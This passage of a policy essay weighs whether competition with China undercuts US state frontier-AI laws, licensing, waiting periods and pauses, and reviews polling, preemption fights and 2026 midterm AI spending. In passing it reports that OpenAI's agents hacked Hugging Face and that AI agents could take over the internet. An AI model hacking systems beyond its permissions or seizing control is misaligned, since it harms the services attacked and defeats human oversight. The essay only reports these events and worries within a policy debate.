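| Published safety framework | None required; the safety assessment goes to the regulator | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
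| Incident reports | Illegal content and illegal use | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | None in the Interim Measures, though users may complain to regulators | Bars retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic risks |
| Penalties | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, prosecution for crimes | Up to $1 million per violation |

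China makes companies file a chatbot's model with the government and wait before the public can use it, which no American state does. But on catastrophic risk, the subject of the state frontier bills, no Chinese rule described here makes a developer publish a prevention plan or report that it has lost control of a model. Research is also largely exempt from the filing system.

China regulates AI companies more strictly than American states do, in the sense that its government has more power over them. The Interim Measures let regulators suspend a service, while California's attorney general can seek a fine, which would matter little to a large developer. But most of China's stricter rules serve censorship and consumer protection. Its filing system has a different purpose from SB 53, so it does not support safety advocates who cite it as proof that Beijing already does what SB 53 does.

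How strictly regulators apply the rules may matter more than their wording. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that translated the national standard, doubts that China can enforce its more stringent measures in such a competitive industry. The Interim Measures call for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, which leaves officials room to favor companies the government wants to succeed. They could accept those companies' filings quickly, overlook faults they would punish in a smaller firm, and use the same rules to keep out foreign competitors. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, so the largest developers had a say in the tests they have to pass.

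This is a reason for suspicion more than a documented pattern, because the public lists show which services completed a filing, but not how long each company waited or what officials overlooked. State power can also hurt a successful company. Wang describes how the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country and then blocked its sale to Meta. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, largely vanished from public view for five years after criticizing financial regulators, whereas an American executive who dislikes SB 53 can denounce it publicly.

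For the race, what counts is how much time the Chinese rules cost. The previous section estimated the lead lost to an American delay as (1 − *s*) × *t*, where *t* is the delay and *s* is the share of Chinese progress that comes from American models. If Chinese rules cost Chinese developers a further *u* days,

lead lost = (1 − *s*) × *t* − *u*.

With *t* at six days, the generous estimate for SB 53, even a week of Chinese delay would cancel the loss. The two months or more that a filing takes would be too high a value for *u*, because the wait postpones a public launch in China, and the company can meanwhile train its next model or sell abroad. Companies also don't seem to repeat the whole process for each new version. Only one service changed its filed information in September and October 2026, while 133 new ones completed a filing, and under the national standard, an important update needs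 only an in-house assessment.

Nobody has measured *u*, but it is probably above zero because censorship takes engineers' time and a late launch costs revenue. Premise 4 is correct if it means that China has no counterpart to SB 53, but not if it means that Chinese developers work without regulatory burdens.

### Chinese models in California and New York

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and makes no exception for foreign companies, so in principle it covers a Chinese company that offers a large enough model to Californians. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will apply in the same way to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York. On paper, neither law favors a Chinese developer over an American one selling in the same state.

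It is less clear that any Chinese model is large enough. Both laws start at 10²⁶ operations, and a common approximation for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but very large models often use only a small fraction of them at a time. Take a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. It needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would add to this. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the line, and Chinese developers have much less computing power, so many of the best Chinese models probably fall below it too.

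Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold for the full duties, but a Chinese start-up's might not be. A start-up below the threshold would have only the basic duties, as a small American company does, and California could not fine it for ignoring them.

Enforcement against a large Chinese developer would depend on what it owns in the United States. A company that sells subscriptions to Californians would struggle to argue that California courts lack authority over it. If it had an American subsidiary or bank account, the attorney general could collect a fine from that. If everything it owned was in China, the state would have to ask a Chinese court for help, and courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines. Neither state law expressly lets officials block the model, while Article 20 of the Interim Measures gives China's regulator that power over foreign services.

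Opponents of the state laws have a fair point, because some Chinese developers could probably ignore SB 53 and American developers can't. Ignoring it would save a developer only the small cost of complying.

Publishing a model's weights makes enforcement even harder. Under SB 53, making a frontier model available for others to use or modify counts as deploying it, so a covered developer would have to issue the usual report when it posted the weights. After that, the developer might never learn of an incident, because other people would be running copies on their own machines. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity also lists the inability to repair every copy as a weakness of open models.

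An American cloud company that only runs a downloaded Chinese model has not trained it, so it doesn't take on the developer's duties. But an American start-up that fine-tunes a large enough Chinese model might itself become a frontier developer, because the original training run counts towards the threshold. The state could then easily take legal action against the start-up, which might not be true of the Chinese company that trained the model.

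## How the argument applies to licensing and pauses

The China argument is weak against SB 53 because the law doesn't delay any release. Other laws can cause real delays by letting officials require tests before a release or block it, by making companies wait a fixed number of days, or by stopping frontier development altogether. The longer the delay a proposal can cause, the more of the American lead it can use up, and the harder it becomes to dismiss premise 3 of the paired charge, that the lead is too small to survive the delay. This mattered more during 2026 because some of the best-known supporters of disclosure laws began asking for stronger laws.

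### Testing before release and the power to block

Anthropic changed its position in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that disclosure had been the right thing to ask for while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to guard against political favoritism.

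Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. President Trump had just signed an executive order on AI, and Amodei thought it should go further by making testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

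Sacks attacked this kind of agency in the same month. He told Fox Business that the country could lose the race with "an FDA for AI", and that he saw something "almost like a moral panic" around the technology. He feared that Americans would "shoot ourselves in the foot and then hand this incredible technology to China". But he also described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said the government should act if there was evidence of a problem. He was therefore not treating *p*, the chance of a catastrophe, as zero, and his case against an agency depended mainly on the delay it would cause.

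In August, David Sacks compared the agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with waiting in line. He wrote that a "DMV for AI" would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

The worry about queues is reasonable, and Amodei's own June essay offers some of the best evidence for it. He complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. A tenth of that is about nine months, as long as the entire American lead by Sacks's higher estimate. Amodei wants regulators to approve drugs faster, and his main model for regulating AI is aviation, but he sets no deadline for the tests. A statute could limit delays by letting a company release its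 model if the agency raised no objection within, say, 30 days. Without a deadline, an agency short of competent staff could hold up every American developer for months.

Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers still compete despite safety rules, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. The first point addresses the complaint that rules destroy competition, but not the one about China, because closing an unsafe restaurant doesn't help a rival country. The nuclear comparison is closer, but the American government ran its own weapons program and could decide how long its rules delayed it.

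Amodei had been answering a different accusation, that Anthropic wanted rules only Anthropic could easily meet. He said the company tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage. This answers the charge of regulatory capture reasonably well, but it partly supports Sacks's argument about China, because the American lead rests on what those frontier developers can do.

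### Delays that came from Washington

By then the federal government had itself delayed American models. Trump's order created a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

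Anyone who thinks every month counts should object to those 19 days at least as strongly as to SB 53, which has not taken a model off the market. The US probably lost much less than 19 days in the race, though, unless Anthropic's own researchers also lost access. Early access may cause no delay if the company hands over the model while it finishes its own tests.

The greater harm may have been abroad. Kahn describes the June action as a restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and reports that it helped prompt a British government review of how losing American models would affect British businesses. Customers who can't count on American models have a reason to consider Chinese ones. A licensing law could have the same effect if officials used it unpredictably, even if it never slowed research.

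### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei went beyond testing and called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

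He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Their governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

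Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination could provide that time while preserving the American lead. But the lead is shorter than a year or two, so the United States could keep it only if China slowed down too. He proposed to force part of that slowdown by asking Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and the remote use of data centers abroad.

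Amodei (2026) followed on November 30 with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its most novel element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The company could still sell the model during that time. The waiting period is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can follow.

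The same outline would let the government stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Parekh describes this as close to a "license to train" and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and postponed the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

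### The objections and the replies

Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the idea of a slowdown two days before the September essay. In 2025 he said America could win by racing ahead. Nvidia has an obvious interest in avoiding a slowdown. Parekh points out that limiting the computing used for AI research, one of two methods Amodei floated in September, would directly reduce demand for chips. Amodei has since come to prefer limits based on what models can do. Huang's advice also addresses only the fear of China, and if the danger is losing control of AI, a faster race would bring it sooner.

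Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were so worried, and to stop asking for permission to "form a cartel". He argued that they already faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliable models. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted him approvingly and added that "global pacing" would mean giving up the American edge.

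Amodei answered the point about liability in November, writing that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits and that lawsuits alone would not ensure safety. Sacks's advice also fits badly with his own warning about months, because the country would lose as much time if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down voluntarily as it would if a statute required them to. He could argue that companies would slow down more efficiently by choice than under a regulator, but that is an argument about regulators, not China.

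The Free Beacon's objection depends on what China does. If both countries slow by the same amount, the American lead in months need not change. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If he is right about what Beijing will accept, the editorial has a point, because the United States might have to give up part of its lead in the negotiations.

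Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a plan requiring developers to be able to pull models back would keep American companies from publishing their best open-weight models. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that left room for open weights while dealing with their specific risks, but he has to show how a government could reverse an open-weight release.

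China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. The reaction proves little about who would gain from a slowdown, since Beijing would object to the chip controls whatever it thought of the slowdown. But it suggests that asking for cooperation and containment together makes cooperation harder to get.

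### What a wait would do to the lead

The proposed wait is specific enough to compare with the lead. Take Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, count a month as 30 days, and assume the worst for the United States: every day of waiting is a full day of lost progress, and China continues at full speed. The share of the lead that one wait uses up is then

share lost = length of wait ÷ length of lead.

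A 60-day wait equals about 22 percent of a nine-month lead (60 ÷ 270), and a 90-day wait equals 50 percent of a six-month lead (90 ÷ 180). The table applies the same harsh assumption to other delays.

| Delay, if all of it is lost | Share of a nine-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with SB 53 for a year (generous estimate, 6 days) | 2% | 3% |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models (19 days) | 7% | 11% |
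| Early government access (30 days) | 11% | 17% |
| Waiting period (60 days) | 22% | 33% |
| Waiting period (90 days) | 33% | 50% |
| One-year pause | 133% | 200% |

The true loss from a single wait would be smaller. Chinese developers would slow down somewhat too, depending on *s*, the share of their progress that comes from American models. A company can also do other useful work in the meantime, such as testing the new model or continuing its research with the previous one. Let *w* be the share of the wait that overlaps with work the company would have done anyway, and *t* the length of the wait. Then, roughly,

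lead lost = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *w*) × *t*.

Suppose, using invented values, that *s* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.5. A 60-day wait then shortens the lead by 18 days and a 90-day wait by 27 days, which is 7 to 15 percent of the lead instead of 22 to 50 percent.

But the wait would apply again to each new frontier model, and the delays would add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total with a simulation of how AI might automate its own development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They consider this disappointingly little, and explain that researchers would carry on with a model only slightly worse than the newest. For someone worried about China, it is a lot. If Chinese developers lost no time, a 126-day delay would use up between 47 and 70 percent of the lead.

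Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project. Lifland stresses that the numbers are very uncertain, and generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

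These estimates make the China argument a serious objection to a wait that only the United States adopts. The wait could still be worthwhile, because a rule that delays dangerous work is also likely to remove more of the danger than a published report does. In the earlier inequality, the wait raises both *q*, the added chance of losing the lead, and *r*, the share of the danger removed. The decision then depends on what safety researchers could accomplish in four months, which the simulations don't estimate.

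According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If such controls set Chinese developers back four months, they would make up for the whole simulated delay. An opponent can correctly answer that if Congress passed the controls without the wait, America would keep a longer lead. The controls could therefore offset the wait, but they are not a reason to adopt it.

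A disclosure duty has no comparable cumulative effect. The company must write a report for each new model, but it can use the model in its own research from the first day.

### A pause that includes China

Under any plausible adjustment, a long pause by the United States alone would still sacrifice much of its lead. A one-year pause is longer than the entire lead, and even with *s* at 0.4 it would shorten the lead by more than seven months. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On December 6 he wrote on X that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The pause would also have to be verifiable, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic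 CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

Amodei called the chance that China would join "very low" but said "we should try". He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies adopting their own controls and restricting China's access to technology, while China limited its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. The prediction that China would limit itself is a guess about Beijing's motives, though China's regulators have published their own warnings about losing control of AI.

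Verification matters because each country might prefer a joint slowdown to a race but still race for fear of slowing down alone. A promise does little to remove that fear if neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains this problem for readers who want a slowdown for ordinary reasons such as lost jobs, and surveys methods that one or both countries could use to check on the other.

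Some people who think AI could kill everyone accept much of the China argument here. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that Washington was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the country could without losing to China. Amodei would not have the United States pause first on its own. Lifland's plan risks some of the American lead for a chance at an agreement, and how much it would lose depends on how quickly Washington would recognize that negotiations had failed.

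Others think the existing proposals are far too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the only safe choice is to stop. The comparison leaves out China, and the dispute over a pause is largely about what China would do.

State legislatures are badly placed to meet Amodei's condition. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and California cannot inspect a data center in China. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September avoided this problem by urging all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down that outsiders could verify, in addition to government action. Such a voluntary agreement could cover Chinese laboratories only if they chose to join. The "speed limits" that California's attorney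 general and a state senator have proposed would be compulsory, but California could enforce them far more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. The China argument fits this proposal better than any other state proposal, unless its sponsors make the limits depend on an agreement that only the federal government can negotiate.

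## How voters and lawmakers responded to the message

By late 2026, the China argument had helped produce an executive order against state AI laws but no act of Congress, and it had not stopped California or New York from passing frontier AI laws. In polls, voters mostly wanted the United States to lead in AI and also wanted safety rules. When they had to choose, more of them usually chose the rules.

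### The governors

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was the biggest victory for opponents of the state frontier bills, but his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted with a hostile commentary, did not mention China. Newsom also rejected the related claim that California has no role in regulating AI's "potential national security implications". He added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

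Newsom's veto message may not include all his reasons for rejecting the bill. Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom rejected it because it covered too few models, and thought the reason was more likely to be lobbying, worry about innovation or presidential ambition. a16z's warnings about China may therefore have influenced Newsom privately, but so may anything else in its 14-page letter.

The argument's effect on the next two laws is just as hard to see. Newsom signed SB 53 after the White House had declared global dominance in AI its aim, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly after Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. Both governors must have known the China argument when they signed. Lobbyists got both laws weakened, but they also had arguments about liability and vague drafting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an academic paper, argues that the story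 of an arms race limits regulation by narrowing what governments will consider. SB 53's modest demands are equally consistent with that account and with an ordinary fight over liability.

### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas used the China argument to support a 10-year moratorium on all state AI laws, which he wanted to add to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary of a revised version of the proposal, warned that without quick action America might cede its dominance to China.

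Under the revised moratorium, Congress would provide $500 million to help states deploy AI, and any state that took a share would have to stop enforcing its restrictions on AI for 10 years. The committee therefore called the pause voluntary. Of the $500 million, $25 million would go to negotiating bulk purchases, and an equal split of the rest would have given each of the 50 states $9.5 million. The summary includes no example of a state law that had slowed a developer, and no state law on frontier AI was in force at the time.

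On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had led the opposition. In a speech quoted in Politico's *Poll* (2026), she said Congress couldn't block states from protecting their residents until it had passed a federal law that protected them. Her objection didn't address the race with China. The lopsided vote also makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

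Senators could believe that the US was in an AI race with China and still vote this way, because the chip controls that Transformer describes as central to Biden's strategy did not require any action by California's legislature.

The moratorium returned within months. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) found Republicans openly split over the moratorium in November, with Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene defending states' right to make their own AI laws. Congress again declined to pass it, and in December Trump issued an executive order instead.

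Trump justified his executive order by saying that a clutter of state rules was too risky in the race with China, according to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge in court state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and he threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that had them. The White House said it would spare laws that protected children and consumers or prevented fraud.

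Six months later, Levy found no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any money. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill almost unanimously. The bill went further than California or New York by requiring an independent audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies.

The White House had more success with Republican legislatures. It sent Utah lawmakers a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill modeled on the California and New York laws, and the bill stalled. In Florida, the House refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights", and its speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. Loyalty to Trump explains both outcomes at least as well as fear of China does.

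The order also left the administration needing a federal law. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht described the order as a check that David Sacks had written and his allies then had to cash. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that focused on preempting state rules, according to CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash*. In June, members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft. Politico reported that many Democrats preferred to wait for the midterm elections because they considered the proposed federal safeguards weaker than the state laws they would replace.

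Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Hashim thinks strong federal AI legislation is now much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the new majority to divide over what such a law should contain (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Congress could still preempt state AI laws, but Democrats have little reason to agree unless the federal rules are at least as strong.

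### Polls that make voters choose

Many of the organizations that poll on this question have a side in the argument. America's New Majority Project, which ran a survey in May 2024, belongs to the company of Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. The AI Policy Institute, whose June 2024 poll TIME reported, advocates caution about AI. Blue Rose Research tests messages for Democrats and published its figures in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The news organizations Politico and Fox News ran two of the other polls, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes the Fox News survey.

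| Poll | Sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | 2,000 registered voters | Which is the greater risk to Americans' safety: rapid AI development at home, or China becoming the world leader? | 43% said China, a plurality |
| AI Policy Institute (TIME), June 2024 | American voters | Use the American lead to enforce safety rules, or build fast to outpace China | 50% to 23% for safety |
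| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 people | Help for workers who lose jobs to AI, even if it limits profits, or incentives to outcompete the world, even if jobs disappear | 58% to 20% for workers |
| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters | Safe AI even if China develops faster, or speed to beat China even with fewer safeguards | "MAGA" Trump voters 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |

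The wording of the questions explains much of the variation. In the AI Policy Institute's question, the United States used its lead to enforce safety, so respondents could choose safety without giving anything up to China. When another 2024 poll simply asked whether Trump should prioritize staying ahead of China or keeping Americans safe, respondents chose safety by only 15 points, according to *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024). Gingrich's pollsters asked respondents to compare dangers rather than policies, and China ranked first.

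Blue Rose Research asked the most loaded question in the table, since anyone who chose competition also had to accept that companies would profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accused the firm of using leading questions and false choices, but agreed that people's anxieties about AI were real. The Fox News wording is less loaded but still favors caution, since few people will say they oppose being careful.

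Politico's question was the fairest of these because it stated a downside for each position, and it produced the closest result. But the published split covers only people who voted for Trump in 2024, and Republicans care more about the race with China, so the makeup of that group may explain the close result as much as the wording does.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the most direct test of the message among voters as a whole. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if this might cede the lead to China. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it on those terms. A year earlier, the same firm had found that majorities wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China down.

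Safety wins by a much wider margin when pollsters leave China out of the choice. Gallup found that 80 percent would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred speed. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, published as *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. But the race looks just as popular when pollsters don't mention safety rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of the 2,000 people surveyed rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance. A campaign on either side can therefore quote a large, accurate number from a poll that didn't measure how voters weigh safety against the race with China.

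Pollsters can also word a question so that it presents China as a threat. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, first told 2,076 registered voters that China's latest models were on a par with America's. It then offered them three answers, two expressing concern and one expressing none. Only 23 percent said they were unconcerned.

These results are a problem for the China argument, because many voters chose regulation even when the question's wording ("even if" China gains) assumed that it would slow the country down. But it is easy to accept a hypothetical loss in a survey, and "stricter rules" could mean a published safety plan to one person and a ban on new models to another. None of these questions was about a law that would take a developer a few days a year to follow.

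A more basic problem with warning Americans that they are about to lose the lead is that most of them don't think they have it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. Older Republicans are probably the most receptive audience for the warning. In the same survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. So did 54 percent of Republicans, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

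### Tests of the message

A poll records what people already think. To learn whether the China argument changes minds, researchers have to measure opinion with and without it.

The argument did best in a survey by America's New Majority Project, which asked respondents the same question twice. At first, 66 percent wanted policies that limited rapid AI development and 19 percent wanted the fastest development possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50 percent wanted limits and 33 percent wanted the fastest development. The margin for limits shrank from 47 points to 17, a large shift for one argument.

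The message would probably shift opinion less in a real campaign than it did in the survey. Respondents heard no counterargument, and there was no comparison group who answered twice without hearing about China. Some people may have changed their answers because they noticed what the pollsters wanted. Even so, the sponsor concluded that the threat of China could "soften" support for restrictions and that rapid development remained a minority position.

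GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a randomized experiment conducted several years before ChatGPT. Some respondents read a short article urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China, others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to war, and a comparison group read no article. The article about staying ahead changed respondents' preferences very little. One of the warnings, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced support for more military spending on AI by 27 percent. The experiment concerned military investment and cooperation with China, so it is only indirect evidence about safety laws, and the public now knows far more about AI.

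The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed people arguments for and against a proposal to test AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that excessive caution would hurt innovation, but 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. This suggests that a message can be persuasive on its own and still be less persuasive than a reply.

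Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which people turned a dial as they listened to scripts for and against safety rules. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. The claim that AI "doomers" and state safety laws hand the lead to China relies on the same premise, but most of these men concluded that the two countries needed a binding agreement.

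The focus groups also provide a rough test of the "doomer" half of the claim. In July, conservatives were unmoved when the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. In August, the researchers replaced those names with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and listeners stopped treating catastrophic risk as fearmongering. This suggests that ridicule works best before people have heard an example of the danger, though focus groups are too small to measure national opinion, and Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules.

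### Paid influencers

In May 2026 *WIRED* reported that Build American AI was offering influencers $5,000 a video to warn their followers about Chinese AI. The group, which Nathan Leamer directs, is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future.

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which retells the *WIRED* story, describes a campaign in two phases. At first, influencers praised American AI in lifestyle posts about family routines and productivity. Later, marketing agencies asked for videos presenting China's progress as a threat to American jobs, privacy and security. In the suggested scripts, creators cooked or looked after children while mentioning that it was important for the United States to stay ahead. The choice of creators suggests that the campaign was meant to reach parents and other people who don't follow technology policy.

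Some of the first posts were labeled as advertisements, but they did not always make clear who had paid for them. Viewers who heard a mother worry about Chinese AI would have judged the message differently if they had known that investors and executives with a stake in AI regulation were behind it. Some creators turned the work down because they disliked the emphasis on China.

Build American AI was paying to frighten Americans about China, much as Sacks accused wealthy donors of doing with AI. The spending doesn't show that anyone changed their mind in either case.

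### The midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws, while its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

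The industry's side had less money than its opponents. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want more. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a slightly higher combined total of $79 million, spread over 68 seats. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

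Leading the Future changed its approach as the campaign went on. In November 2025 its spokesman asked Weigel who should control AI, "The United States or China?" Days later its nonprofit arm began running ads calling for national standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. After the primaries it mostly avoided close races. Stan, citing *WIRED*, says it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

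White (2026) tracked election spending contest by contest in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The table lists some of the contests in which AI groups took a side.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
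| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |

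The figure for Graham comes from Stan, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Gage lists Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative ally of Leading the Future. In Kansas, the alliance paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican the alliance supported there also lost.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. All 11 candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that oppose the industry, lost. But almost any group that opposed Republicans in close races would have done well in 2026. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including Marques, whom the pro-safety side had helped. A Democratic wave explains that pattern better than voters' views on AI regulation or China.

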